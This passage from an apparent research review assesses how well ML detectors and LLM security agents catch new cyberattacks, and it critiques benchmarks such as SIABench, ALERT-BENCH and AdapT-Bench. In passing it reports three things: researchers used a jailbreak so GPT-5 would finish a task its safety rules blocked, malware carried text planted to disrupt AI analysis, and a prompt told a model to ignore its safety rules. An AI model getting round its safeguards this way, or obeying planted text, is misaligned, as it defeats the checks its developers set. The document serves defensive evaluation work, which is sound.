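A detector's performance on altered attacks poorly predicted its performance on unseen families. XGBoost did as well as Random Forest on altered attacks but found only about half as many attacks from unseen families. All four detectors caught floods from many machines when that family was left out of training, probably because the training data still included floods from a single machine. A test that held out only that family would have made all four look perfect at detecting new attacks.

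High recall on the polished phishing emails in Hasan and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can recognise a known scam in better English. It is weak evidence that the model would detect a scam that works in a different way.

Results also varied widely between runs, which the averages hide. Random Forest detected more than 80% of unseen port scans in two runs and about a quarter in the other three. The runs differed only in the random choice of flows and the detector's random starting point. An organisation that tested a detector only once could therefore get a very misleading result.

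AUROC can be misleading here too. On unseen port scans, XGBoost had an AUROC of 95 but a recall of only 10% at a threshold that produced few false alarms. It gave most of the scans higher risk scores than most harmless traffic, but not higher than the most unusual 1% of that traffic.

Zaro also trained two detectors on harmless traffic alone, so that they would flag anything unusual. These detectors caught only 10.5% and 4.6% of attacks on average at the same target false-positive rate. Harmless traffic includes a lot of odd behaviour, and most of the attacks didn't stand out from it.

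In a test with later traffic, false-positive rates rose from the target of 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%, even though the recordings covered only five days. Recall on unseen attack families fell further for all three detectors in the same test. On a second dataset, Random Forest found 83% of attacks from unseen families, XGBoost 71% and 1D-CNN 29%. Altered attacks were easier to detect than attacks from unseen families in every case, but the gap varied by detector and dataset.

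These percentages don't apply to LLMs, which may have learned what a port scan is without labelled examples. But Zaro's method would work for LLMs if the researchers also accounted for pretraining.

### LLMs that read network traffic

Researchers usually turn each network flow into a short text before giving it to an LLM. *From Flows to Words* (Rehman, Shah and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of attacks and normal traffic, and prompted LLMs without fine-tuning them. Each text contained rounded measurements and warnings about suspicious patterns, such as a burst of packets or a large imbalance between data sent and received. The model had to return a verdict and a probability in a fixed format, and the researchers chose the decision threshold on a small separate sample.

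Without guidance, the models often gave the same verdict for every flow. Instructions and warnings helped considerably. On 200 flows, half of them attacks, a 7-billion-parameter model reached a macro-F1 of about 0.78. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless flows, so a tool that flagged every flow would score 0.33.

A smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, had an F1 of about 0.68 on 1,000 flows. Flagging every flow as an attack would score 0.67 if half of the flows were attacks, as the description of the method suggests, and if F1 refers to attacks alone. The model may therefore have been almost useless. Performance fell again with 2,000 flows. A larger test isn't harder in itself, so the early results may have depended on a favourable sample, or on prompts that suited the first flows better than later ones. Conventional detectors trained on the same data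 were faster and more stable.

The attacks in the test were not necessarily new to the models, even though nobody had fine-tuned the models. Rehman and colleagues designed the warnings partly from statistics on the dataset, UNSW-NB15, and the models' pretraining data may have included descriptions of it. The study also didn't compare results on attack families that the prompts covered with results on families they left out. It mainly tests whether an LLM can follow written rules about traffic when it has much less evidence than an agent that can search logs.

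### Looking up similar attacks

Retrieval lets an organisation add information about an attack without retraining the model. *Lightweight LLMs for Network Attack Detection in IoT Networks* (Sudasinghe, Liyanage and Pussewalage, 2026) tested this on traffic from internet-connected devices such as cameras and smart speakers. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small open model, on harmless traffic and 23 types of attack, and left out ten other types.

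Each of the ten contributed 1,000 flows, of which 70% went into a searchable collection with their labels and the rest were used for testing. The software found the three stored flows most similar to each test flow and added them to the prompt with their labels. The model then named the attack.

The model identified the attack type correctly 42.6% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten types. It identified two types of flood attack about 95% of the time, but its accuracy on the other eight types, including password guessing and malicious database commands, was about 29%.

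The fine-tuned model had not been trained on these attacks, but the system could search about 700 labelled examples of each type. The test therefore measures how well the system adapts after analysts have identified an attack and collected examples, not whether it would detect the attack the first time.

It is also unclear how much the LLM contributed. In 63% of cases, at least one of the three retrieved flows had the right label. The example prompt offers only the retrieved labels as possible answers, so the model may have had only one to three options. Sudasinghe and colleagues don't compare the LLM with a simple program that copies the label of the most similar flow.

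All the flows in this test were attacks, so it could not measure the false-positive rate. The researchers' separate test on known attacks included harmless traffic, and the model recognised only 48 of 100 harmless flows, a false-positive rate of 52%. It labelled about 97% of attacks as some kind of attack, though not always the right one. At these rates, in a queue of 10,000 flows of which 1% were attacks, the model would raise more than 5,000 false alarms, and fewer than 2% of the flows it flagged would be real attacks.

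### LLMs that write detection rules

An LLM can also write rules for other software to apply. *GenTI* (Hadi, Yasmin and Shoker, 2026) uses an LLM to write rules for Snort and Suricata, two open-source programs that compare network traffic with patterns of known attacks. Once an analyst has approved a rule, the program can check traffic against it much faster than an LLM could, and the same traffic always gets the same result.

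Hadi and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B, an open model, on more than 150,000 network rules and 50,000 rules for recognising malicious files. The model drafts a rule from an analyst's description of a threat and samples of the malicious traffic. Their software tests the rule on attacks and harmless traffic, and sends the model feedback if the rule misses attacks or raises too many false alarms. Final checks cover the rule's syntax, logic and behaviour on further harmless traffic.

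The full system detected 87.4% of unseen attacks, compared with about 45% for the baseline, which is apparently the same model with prompting alone. The false-positive rate was 2.3% for the full system and 8.5% for the baseline. In a queue of 10,000 items containing 100 attacks, the baseline would catch 45 attacks and raise about 842 false alarms, while the full system would catch 87 and raise about 228.

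However, Hadi and colleagues give conflicting values for several of the final results.

| Result for the full system | One value | Other value |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen attacks detected | 87.4% | 88.4% |
| Known attacks detected | 98.2% | 94.2% |
| Security effectiveness | 85.9% | 89.4% |

The difference between known and unseen attacks is 10.8 points with the first pair of values and 5.8 with the other, so it is uncertain how much harder the unseen attacks were to detect. Security effectiveness is the average of recall and the share of harmless traffic that the rules leave alone. A recall of 87.4% and a false-positive rate of 2.3% should give 92.6%, which matches neither value. The score may come from different test data, but Hadi and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. They also don't give the number of unseen attacks, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

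The conflicting figures for unseen attacks differ by only one point, too little to affect the reported improvement. The meaning of "unseen" matters more. Hadi and colleagues use it for attack patterns that were not explicitly in the training rules, but they don't describe how they checked this. Their training data include large public rule collections, which may contain rules for the same malware or close relatives of it.

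The unseen attacks came from a public website that shares recordings of malware traffic. DeepSeek-7B's pretraining data may have included descriptions of these attacks. It is also unclear whether the model received samples from the same recordings before it wrote the rules. If it did, the result shows that the system can write a working rule from a sample of an attack. That would save analysts time, but someone would have to find the attack first.

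To test detection of undiscovered attacks, the researchers would have to finish the rules before looking at the test traffic. They would also have to use attacks that became public after DeepSeek-7B's training data ended and remove rules for related malware from the fine-tuning data.

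## Investigating unfamiliar attacks with LLM agents

A classifier judges an attack only from the data it is given, but an LLM agent can look for more. An agent is an LLM that can use tools repeatedly before it answers, for example to search a log database. Even if an attack is new, the agent may find a trace in the logs that it recognizes. It may also search in the wrong place, find nothing and close the alert.

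### The investigation loop

Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, describe an agent that works in a loop:

1. The agent receives an alert or a question and a description of the available data.
2. It forms a hypothesis about what happened and decides what evidence would test it.
3. It runs a command or a database query.
4. It reads the results, or a summary if they are long.
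5. It revises the hypothesis and returns to step 3, or gives a verdict.

The loop ends when the agent answers, gives up or runs out of rounds. In one example, the agent had to find out whether anyone had scanned a network for open ports. It ran Tshark, a program for reading recorded network traffic, and the output was so long that the software split it into five parts and summarised them in turn. The results showed that one computer had scanned another by trying to connect to many of its ports.

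An attack can get lost at three points in this loop:

- The agent never makes the query that would return the evidence.
- The query returns the evidence, but the agent doesn't report it.
- The agent gives nearly every case the same verdict, whatever the evidence.

When an attack is unfamiliar, an agent is at particular risk of not running the queries it needs, because it tends to search for signs of familiar attacks. For example, if an intruder has stolen a session cookie (a small piece of data that keeps a user signed in), an agent checking for password guessing would search for failed logons and find none. It might then close the alert, even though that search could not have found this attack.

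### Alerts that come with their evidence

SIABench, a benchmark by Jajodia and colleagues, includes 135 alerts from two public datasets. Two open-source detection programs raised the alerts on recorded network traffic. For each alert, the agent gets the alert text and a file of about 10,000 network packets, and has to decide whether the alert is real or false.

| Model | Real alerts, first dataset | False alerts, first dataset | Real alerts, second dataset | False alerts, second dataset |
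|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 27 of 30 |
| GPT-5 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 30 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 47 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 26 of 30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 14 of 30 |

The numbers show how many alerts each model judged correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 96% of the first 100 right, but half of those alerts were real attacks. If only 1% of a queue of 10,000 alerts were attacks, the same error rates would produce 792 false alarms along with the 100 real attacks.

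The task also leaves out much of the search, because someone has already picked the right stretch of traffic. The attacks include password guessing, floods and the Mirai botnet, which security researchers have documented for years. In the first dataset, harmless and malicious traffic came from separate recordings, so a model could do well by judging whether the whole file looked like an attack, without connecting anything in it to the alert.

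SIABench's longer investigations are harder. They cover 25 incidents with 229 questions, such as which file the victim downloaded or how the attacker stole passwords. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered an average of 82% of the questions about each incident, but it got every question right for only eight incidents. GPT-5 averaged 81% and fully solved five.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered about 11% of the questions incorrectly, ran out of rounds on 5% and gave up on 2%. Many failures came from earlier ones. For instance, a model that could not extract a malicious file from the traffic also failed the later questions about that file. Weaker models often settled for an obvious clue. When asked who had scanned the network, they named the address that sent the most packets instead of checking which one had contacted many ports.

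Some material also triggered GPT-5's safety rules, and the researchers used a jailbreak so it could finish. A security team could not count on a jailbreak working. Attackers have noticed this kind of weakness too. The security company ESET found malware containing text meant to disrupt AI analysis, according to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*.

Jajodia and colleagues also used training exercises that appeared after the models' training data ended, to check whether the models had memorised published solutions. On seven of these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 41 of 68 questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 25. Both models did best on an exercise about a flaw in the PHP web software that became public in 2024, where Claude answered eight of nine questions correctly and GPT-4o answered five. They did worst on one about password guessing, where Claude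 answered three of eight correctly and GPT-4o answered two.

The numbers are small, but they fit Jibunoh and colleagues' argument that an attack on a new vulnerability may look familiar. On four other recent exercises, GPT-4o answered 15 of 20 questions correctly, twice its success rate on the first seven, and GPT-5 answered 17. The exercises evidently varied greatly in difficulty, which makes it hard to detect any separate effect of novelty.

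### Searching without an alert

In each test in *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026), an agent gets a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and, with no alert to start from, must submit the exact time of every malicious event. The researchers combined public recordings of 105 attack procedures into 26 simulated campaigns. Their software shifts the times and disguises the names in the recordings, which makes memorised details less useful.

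Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but found only about 4–5% of the malicious events. Chona and colleagues report 3.8% in an April 2026 version of the results that covers five models. *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, from the security conference Black Hat MEA, reports 4.49% and covers 11 models and more than 880 runs. The Indian Express counts 859 runs and reports that none found every threat.

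Simbian, the security company behind the benchmark, also gives a much higher figure, 46%, which it describes as the average share of attack evidence found per tactic. A tactic is a stage or goal of an attack, such as getting in or stealing data. This average can be high even when an agent misses most events. For example, an agent that finds 10 of 1,000 events for one tactic and nine of 10 for another has found under 2% of all events, but the average of 1% and 90% is 45.5%.

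Kumar, Simbian's chief executive, told The Indian Express that the best model found 44 or 45 attack flags out of 100. He seems to have meant the average per tactic, because the share of all flags it found was about a tenth of that.

Chona and colleagues set a pass mark of 50% recall on every tactic. Claude Opus 4.6 reached it on five of 13 tactics, and the other four models in that version reached it on none.

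#### Where the events got lost

The Indian Express reports that Claude Opus 4.6 saw 159 malicious events in an average run and reported 113 of them. If those 113 were about 4.5% of the total, an average campaign had roughly 2,500 malicious events, and the agent's queries would have returned only about 6% of them. The events it saw but didn't report would be only about 2% of the total, so it missed most events because it never made the queries that would have returned them.

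The test may have made some of this loss unavoidable. According to The Indian Express, the agent could see only 10 log entries at a time, and Black Hat MEA gives a limit of 50 queries. The agent could therefore see at most 500 entries, a fifth of the estimated 2,500 malicious events. It might find more by writing queries that return many event times in one row, but that tests database skill as much as the ability to recognise attacks. Some models also stopped before they had used all their queries, apparently treating the search as complete.

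Finding 4% of the events is also different from detecting 4% of the attacks, because one convincing event may be enough for an analyst to start an investigation and find the rest. How often the agent found at least one event from each campaign would be a more informative measure for alerting, but a team that has to remove an intruder needs to know most of what happened.

#### What the contrast with SIABench can show

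| | SIABench alerts, first dataset | Cyber Defense Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Starting point | One alert | No alert |
| Evidence | A selected file of about 10,000 packets | 75,000–135,000 log records |
| Required answer | Real or false | The time of every malicious event |
| Result | 96% of verdicts correct | About 4–5% of events found |

Random guessing would score 50% on the SIABench alerts and close to zero on the Cyber Defense Benchmark. The two benchmarks also differ in models, data and scoring, so the gap between 96% and 4% doesn't measure the effect of unfamiliar attacks.

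The two may hardly differ in familiarity. The Cyber Defense Benchmark decides which events are malicious using Sigma rules, the public detection rules that Tomonaga also used for scoring. Someone must already have described an attack for such a rule to exist. Running the same rules on the logs should therefore find nearly all the events that the LLMs missed.

Simbian, the benchmark's source, sells AI security software and argues that LLMs need a "sophisticated harness", meaning software that supplies them with context and guides their work. This explanation may be right, but Simbian has a commercial interest in showing that LLMs perform badly without such software, which is another reason to treat the benchmark with care. SecurityBrief quotes Simbian as claiming that its own system achieves 95% accuracy at customers, but that figure is not comparable with the benchmark because the data and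 measure differ.

### Errors in both directions

In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) found that models still made many errors when they didn't have to do most of the searching. Their benchmark, AuditBench, gives a model operating-system logs from a short period around the suspicious activity, between four seconds and 36 minutes. The logs record actions such as a program opening a file or connecting to another computer.

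AuditBench has 51 scenarios, of which 15 contain only harmless activity. It covers four tasks:

- decide whether an alert is real;
- find changes that would let an attacker keep access to a computer;
- find connections that an attacker could use to control other computers;
- find data leaving the organisation.

Anand and colleagues tested five models. Several did well at finding stolen data, but on the other tasks the models often reported ordinary activity as an attack. They frequently explained these false alarms by citing odd file or program names, or a large amount of activity. When the models identified an attack correctly, their explanations were mostly accurate.

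Such suspicion can look like skill at detecting new attacks, as it did with Fomin's security-analyst prompt.

Smaller models sometimes matched or beat larger ones. Some models did better on every task when software first condensed the logs into short records of which program did what to which object. For one scenario, this reduced nearly 1.8 million lines to 3,189. Condensing the logs did not consistently help other models, and changing the prompt did not consistently help either. Anand and colleagues therefore advise against using AuditBench to rank models without trying several set-ups for each.

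The attacks in AuditBench come from a public library of simulated attack techniques and an existing public dataset. The models may well have learned about both during pretraining, so AuditBench is not a held-out test.

#### When a search returns nothing

Agents made the opposite error on ALERT-BENCH, which Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. An agent starts with a single alert and has to find the surrounding evidence in a working monitoring system. The test has 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded activity, 225 of them related to an attack.

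Tsegai and colleagues tried five ways of organising the investigation with the same LLM. In the simplest, the agent made a few queries and gave a verdict. The others used repeated queries, a majority vote over several investigations, a review of the agent's own verdict, or a set of checking questions. The five methods missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of attacks.

The agents often took an empty search result as evidence that an alert was harmless, and this was a large part of the problem. When an agent's searches for surrounding activity found nothing, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. But a search can also come back empty because it covers the wrong hour or uses the wrong name.

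Asking the agent to check its work made its verdicts less accurate overall. Self-review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 right ones wrong. The checking questions corrected 25 but made 132 right ones wrong. In many of these reviews, the agent reinterpreted the same evidence without collecting more.

The agents did not investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before passing it on, although closing it is the riskier choice. They ran about the same number of searches in both cases, and in four of the five approaches, the searches before closing an alert returned fewer records.

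These failures would probably be worse with an unfamiliar attack, but ALERT-BENCH can't test this because its attacks are well known. Scans for hidden web pages and for weaknesses in WordPress, a common website program, account for 220 of the 225 attack alerts. The table lists the number of alerts for each detection rule.

| Detection rule | Attack alerts | Harmless alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Web server error | 187 | 0 |
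| Repeated web server errors from one source | 33 | 0 |
| Successful login to the mail server | 0 | 433 |
| Generic intrusion alert | 0 | 275 |
| Start of an encrypted connection | 3 | 273 |
| Antivirus database update | 0 | 25 |
| Fourteen other rules | 2 | 16 |

A program that escalated every web-server alert and closed everything else would catch 220 of the 225 attack alerts with no false alarms. Its F1 would be 0.989, while the best of the five LLM approaches scored 0.744. Whoever wrote the program would need to know in advance that the web-server rules fired only during attacks, information the agents did not have. The program would also do badly at an organisation where web errors are mostly harmless. Still, the comparison shows that the 40% miss rate has little to do with new kinds of attack.

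### Fixing the steps of the investigation

If agents fail to make the right queries, one remedy is to choose some of the queries for them. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) built a workflow that begins with a standard overview of the network logs, including the number of alerts and the most active addresses. An LLM then picks from four prepared queries, can write one of its own, and must choose words to search for in the unstructured logs.

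A second call to the same LLM summarises the results, and a third classifies the case as malicious, harmless, uncertain or needing more evidence. If more evidence is needed, the workflow runs once more.

*What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow*, from Help Net Security, reports a test of GPT-5-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B on an alert whose only text was "Suspicious behaviour". When the models received only the alert and an overview, they flagged none of the true attacks. With the workflow, they flagged an average of 93%, and GPT-5-mini flagged the attack in all 100 runs.

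The four models on their own saw only the overview, while the workflow fetched detailed log entries, so the result shows only that these models could not detect an attack from a summary. Help Net Security overlooks this difference when it says the models had the same data in both cases and attributes the improvement almost entirely to the structure. A fairer comparison would include a model that can query the logs freely without fixed steps.

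The workflow was much less helpful with harmless activity. GPT-5-mini labelled every harmless case uncertain, so an analyst would have to review all of them. The other models also tended to be cautious, to varying degrees.

Eilertsen and colleagues used one half-hour of logs with an attack and one without. The repeated runs measure how consistent the models are on those logs, and the study did not test held-out attacks. The attack consisted of scanning, password guessing and an attempt to break into a web server. The instructions for choosing queries list scanning, repeated login failures and signs of web attacks among the things to look for, so the workflow suited this attack particularly well.

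A different attack might leave traces somewhere the prepared queries don't search. The LLM can look for them with its own queries and search terms, but it will find them only if it chooses the right ones. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025), which proposes standard steps for a wide range of investigation tasks, warns that strict procedures can reduce flexibility with zero-day threats.

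### Dividing the work among agents

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that splits an investigation among several agents. One agent identifies the type of alert, and others collect evidence by following a set procedure for that type. Another agent combines their findings, and the final verdict calls for action if any of the procedures does.

Wei and colleagues compared CORTEX with a single agent that had the same tools. Their data were several thousand investigations from real security teams.

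| Measure | Single agent with tools | CORTEX |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for alerts that need action | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Reported false-positive rate | 24.9% | 14.2% |
| Median time per alert | 45 seconds | 152 seconds |
| Tokens per alert | 4,152 | 23,600 |

The higher F1 suggests a real improvement, but it is unclear which kind of error became rarer. Wei and colleagues say they calculate the false-positive rate from alerts that the system judged to need no action, but mistakes among those alerts would be missed incidents, not false alarms. Wei and colleagues also list recall as a measure but don't include it in their main results.

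CORTEX has seven procedures for events such as new accounts, unusual logins and suspicious commands. One checks for logins more than 500 miles apart within an impossibly short time, which would not catch an attacker in the victim's own city. The example for suspicious commands requires an administrator to have run malicious code, so an attack from an ordinary account might not qualify. Wei and colleagues, several of whom work for the vendor Fluency Security, acknowledge that the system may be sensitive to distribution shift, but they don't report a test on held-out attacks.

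Tsegai and colleagues divided the work differently to address the failures they had seen on ALERT-BENCH. In their system, AIDA, one agent plans the searches and another carries them out. The planner then commits to a proposed verdict, and a third agent, working in a separate context, looks for contradictions and missing evidence. A fourth agent acts as judge and can order another round of searches. The judge requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on.

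AIDA missed seven attack alerts (3.1% of all attack alerts) and passed on 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, including 12 false alarms. The judge corrected 31 wrong proposals without overturning a right one. On a smaller set of alerts, removing the judge lowered F1 from 0.952 to 0.895.

The separate reviewer seems to have helped, whereas self-review did harm, though the system's more persistent searching may also have contributed. The researchers designed AIDA after studying errors on the same 1,247 alerts, so its score is probably higher than it would be on new data. They also didn't hold out any attacks for testing. The seven other recorded scenarios in the source collection would make a better test, although a different scenario may not involve a different kind of attack.

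### Adding current threat information

An LLM's training data may end long before an attack becomes public, so another remedy is to let the agent look up recent reports. ProvSEEK, a system by Mukherjee and Kantarcioglu, combines a searchable collection of threat information with a map of how programs and files on a computer affected one another. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that it has better precision and recall on several public datasets, with little overhead. Those datasets contain recorded attacks, so the gains don't show how well ProvSEEK handles attacks that its threat collection doesn't cover.

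In *CTI-REALM*, Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues test a more demanding use of such reports, in which an agent reads them, examines how the organisation's logs are arranged, and writes a detection rule. The benchmark uses simulated attacks on Linux computers and cloud systems. Microsoft says it runs the rules on records of real attack activity, so an agent can't score well just by naming the technique in a report.

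This is closer to the situation of an organisation that learns of an attack after its model was trained. However, it is not a hold-out test, because the agent reads about the attack first. Any protection also depends on how quickly someone publishes a useful report.

### Running rules alongside the model

Fixed detection rules can find known attacks in logs that are too large for an LLM to read. The results of the Cyber Defense Benchmark suggest using rules to search all the records and the agent to investigate the matches. It then matters less if the LLM fails to search for a known technique, because the rule finds it anyway.

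LLMs can help keep such rules up to date. *A Survey on Agentic Security* describes a system that drafts rules from the text and images in threat reports with 92% precision and 98% recall. Most of the drafts could run as queries. Those percentages measure the quality of the drafts and don't measure how many attacks an organisation would catch.

None of the investigation benchmarks tested rules and an agent together on held-out attacks. GenTI's test on unseen attacks is the closest, but it tested LLM-written rules without an agent investigating alongside them. A fair test would first remove related rules, as was also necessary for GenTI's test, and then compare the remaining rules with and without the agent.

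### Referring cases to a person

The last resort is to have an agent send analysts the alerts it can't resolve. The benefit depends on how well the agent recognises those cases. GPT-5-mini called every harmless case uncertain, which would save analysts no work. AIDA was far more selective. If its error rates carried over to a queue of 10,000 alerts, 1% of them attacks, it would send analysts about 213 alerts, 97 of them real attacks, and wrongly close the other three attacks.

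Those three would be hard to recover. If analysts checked 500 of the closed alerts at random, they would have about a one-in-seven chance of seeing any of the three. Even if they saw one, Bono's experiment suggests that they might accept the agent's explanation and close the alert again.

A more targeted rule would be to refer any alert for which the searches returned no records. Tsegai and colleagues' results support this, since their agents dismissed most of the attack alerts when searches found nothing. The rule is attractive for unfamiliar attacks because it doesn't depend on the agent noticing its own uncertainty. The number of unnecessary referrals would depend on how often searches about harmless alerts also return no records.

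None of these studies tested referral on held-out attacks either. Such a test would have to count the new attacks the agent referred, the harmless alerts it referred with them, and the referred attacks that analysts recognised. Referring every new attack would not ensure that analysts caught them all, since Bono's control group also missed some attacks.

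## Testing language and novelty together

Most tests in languages other than English used familiar kinds of attack, and most tests of new attacks used English text or network data. These tests can't show whether an assistant has extra trouble with an attack that is both new and in another language. Fomin's held-out multilingual jailbreaks differed from the training data in both language and source, whereas *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) tested the effect of language alone. Its detector found more than 94% of jailbreak prompts in six languages left out of training, but the researchers did not also leave out a kind of jailbreak.

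### Four cells and one difference

Testing language and novelty together requires four groups of attacks: familiar and new attacks in English, and familiar and new attacks in another language. The table shows invented results for one assistant.

| Invented recall | Familiar attacks | New attacks | Loss from novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92% | 80% | 12 points |
| Other language | 86% | 60% | 26 points |

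The interaction is the loss from novelty in the other language minus the loss from novelty in English:

interaction = (86 − 60) − (92 − 80) = 14 points

The assistant in the table has 60% recall on new attacks in the other language. If the 6-point loss from language and the 12-point loss from novelty simply added up, its recall would fall from 92% to 74%. It misses 14 more attacks in every hundred than expected from its results on each problem alone.

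New attacks may also be harder to detect than familiar ones for reasons unrelated to novelty. If the same attacks appear in both languages, the extra difficulty should affect both rows and largely cancel out of the interaction, though not out of the losses of 12 and 26 points. A vendor that trains its own detector can control for this by holding out each attack family in turn, so that every family serves as both familiar and new.

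The new attacks must be equally new in both languages. If Korean newspapers described a scam a year before English ones did, a model may have learned about it from Korean text.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. If novelty lowers recall from 95% to 90% in English and from 80% to about 65% in another language, the interaction is about 10 percentage points. But novelty roughly halves the odds of detection (the ratio of attacks caught to attacks missed) in both languages, so there is almost no interaction when measured in odds. Percentage points are more useful to a security team because they show directly how many more attacks are missed. Publishing all four recall figures lets readers calculate both measures.

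### How many attacks the test needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas for the uncertainty of a test score. For recall p measured on n independent attacks, the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If recall is 90%, measuring it with a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires about 139 attacks in each of the four conditions, or 556 in total. The interaction between language and novelty combines all four measurements, each with its own error, so its margin is twice as wide, about 10 points.

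| With 139 attacks per cell and 90% recall | Margin |
|---|---|
| Recall in one cell | ±5 points |
| Average loss from novelty across both languages | ±5 points |
| Loss from novelty in one language | ±7 points |
| Interaction | ±10 points |

Margins are wider when recall is closer to 50%. With the recall figures in the invented example, the interaction would be 14 points with a margin of 13, so the interval would barely exclude zero. At 90% recall, reducing the interaction's margin to 5 points would take about 554 attacks per cell, or 2,216 in total.

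A test can still miss a real interaction by chance. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true interaction must be about 2.8 times its standard error, or about 14 percentage points with 139 attacks per cell and 90% recall.

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, explains why tests for an interaction between two factors often fail to detect it. If the interaction is half as large as the average effect and its standard error is twice as large, detecting it equally reliably takes 16 times as much data. A test with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect would have only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. If the interaction were as large as the average effect, it would take four times as much data.

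These calculations assume that the attacks are independent, but 139 emails from one phishing campaign are closer to one attack than to 139. If the 139 emails instead come from 14 campaigns of about ten each, and results within a campaign have a correlation of 0.3, they carry about as much information as 38 independent emails. Zaro's network detectors caught every attack in some unseen families and almost none in others, so adding families is usually more informative than adding examples of each.

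Results on translations of the same message are also related. In a multilingual maths test that Miller analysed, the correct standard error of the overall score was nearly twice the figure obtained by treating every translation as a separate question. The relationship helps when comparing languages, because if the same attacks tend to be hard in both, a tester can compare the two versions of each attack and remove much of the variation. A correlation of 0.5 between versions would reduce the interaction's margin of error from 10 points to about 7.

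Repeating each question reduces the part of the error that comes from a model's changing answers, but the repeats don't count as extra attacks. In one of Miller's worked examples, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

A team that tests ten languages at the usual 5% threshold has about a 40% chance of finding at least one significant interaction when none exists. Standard corrections reduce this risk because they require stronger evidence for each comparison. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that applies such corrections to comparisons between models and calculates how many items a test needs.

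### Harmless messages in every language

Measuring recall alone could make an assistant that flags too many harmless messages look robust. Suppose an assistant flags 98% of familiar attacks in Thai, 97% of new ones and 40% of harmless messages. Its recall in Thai is only one point lower for new attacks than for familiar ones. If the drop in English is 12 points, the interaction is 1 − 12 = −11 points, which wrongly suggests that Thai protects the assistant against new attacks.

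The test needs harmless messages in both languages, including some unfamiliar ones, such as the first email from a new payroll provider. An assistant that flags anything unusual would do well on new attacks but wrongly flag these messages.

False-positive rates need a narrower margin of error than recall because harmless messages far outnumber malicious ones in a real queue. Estimating a 2% rate to within one percentage point requires about 753 harmless messages per language. Even then, if 99% of a queue of 10,000 messages were harmless, the number of false alarms would be uncertain by about 99 in either direction. Hasan and colleagues had 170 legitimate and nine phishing emails in each language.

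### A phishing benchmark for academics

*Can MLLMs Detect Phishing?* (November 2025) comes closer to the four-cell design than most studies because it varies both the emails and the prompt language. Its benchmark, AdapT-Bench, simulates attacks on university researchers. The developers created 1,000 fictional scholars and used Kimi K2, a model they did not test, to write phishing emails targeting those scholars.

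The test used three sets of emails. Kimi K2 wrote one set from four templates: grant awards, urgent requests to collaborate, peer review scams and fake conference invitations. In another set, an automated check and human reviewers removed weak examples. The third, Kimi 1000, contains 1,000 rougher, more random emails written without fixed templates. Each model received background on the scholar and had to decide whether the email was fraudulent.

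| Accuracy | Filtered emails | Template emails | Kimi 1000 | Kimi 1000, Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 29.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5 | 84.4% | 75.9% | 28.5% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.3% | 66.4% | 48.0% | 44.3% |
| Grok 3 | 95.5% | 93.6% | 51.2% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.6% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

The benchmark also reports the share of attacks that each model missed. For every model and every set, that share and the accuracy add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the test contained only phishing, and the description of the data mentions no legitimate emails. "Accuracy" here is therefore recall, and a program that flagged every email would score 100%.

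GPT-4o caught only two of the 1,000 emails in Kimi 1000, a poor result whatever its false-positive rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 99.0%, but this could mean either that it is excellent at recognising these emails or that it flags almost any email that asks a researcher for something. When the developers added an instruction to ignore safety rules, its misses rose from 1% to 21%, so it doesn't flag every email, though it could still flag most harmless ones.

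#### Whether the emails count as new

AdapT-Bench mostly tests new examples of known attacks. Kimi K2 wrote the benchmark's emails, so the exact texts were probably absent from the tested models' training data, but the emails use old tricks such as fake conferences and bogus grant awards. The developers did not check which kinds of scam the models had already learned about.

The developers conclude that AI detects polished attacks more easily than rough ones. Another explanation for the higher scores on the filtered set is that some emails in Kimi 1000 contain no clear sign of fraud, and filtering would remove many of them. A model asked for a phishing email may write an ordinary invitation to collaborate, with no suspicious link and no request for money or passwords. The email would still have the label "phishing", so a tested model that called it harmless would lose a point. Asking people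 to judge a sample of Kimi 1000, mixed with real invitations, would help settle the question.

#### The effect of a Chinese prompt

The emails were all in English and only the prompt was in Chinese, as when a Chinese-speaking researcher asks whether an English email is a scam. Accuracy on Kimi 1000 fell by 0.1 to 4.7 points with the Chinese prompt. Another table in the same study contradicts this, since its miss rates for "cross-lingual" prompts are identical to the English ones, which would mean that the prompt's language had no effect.

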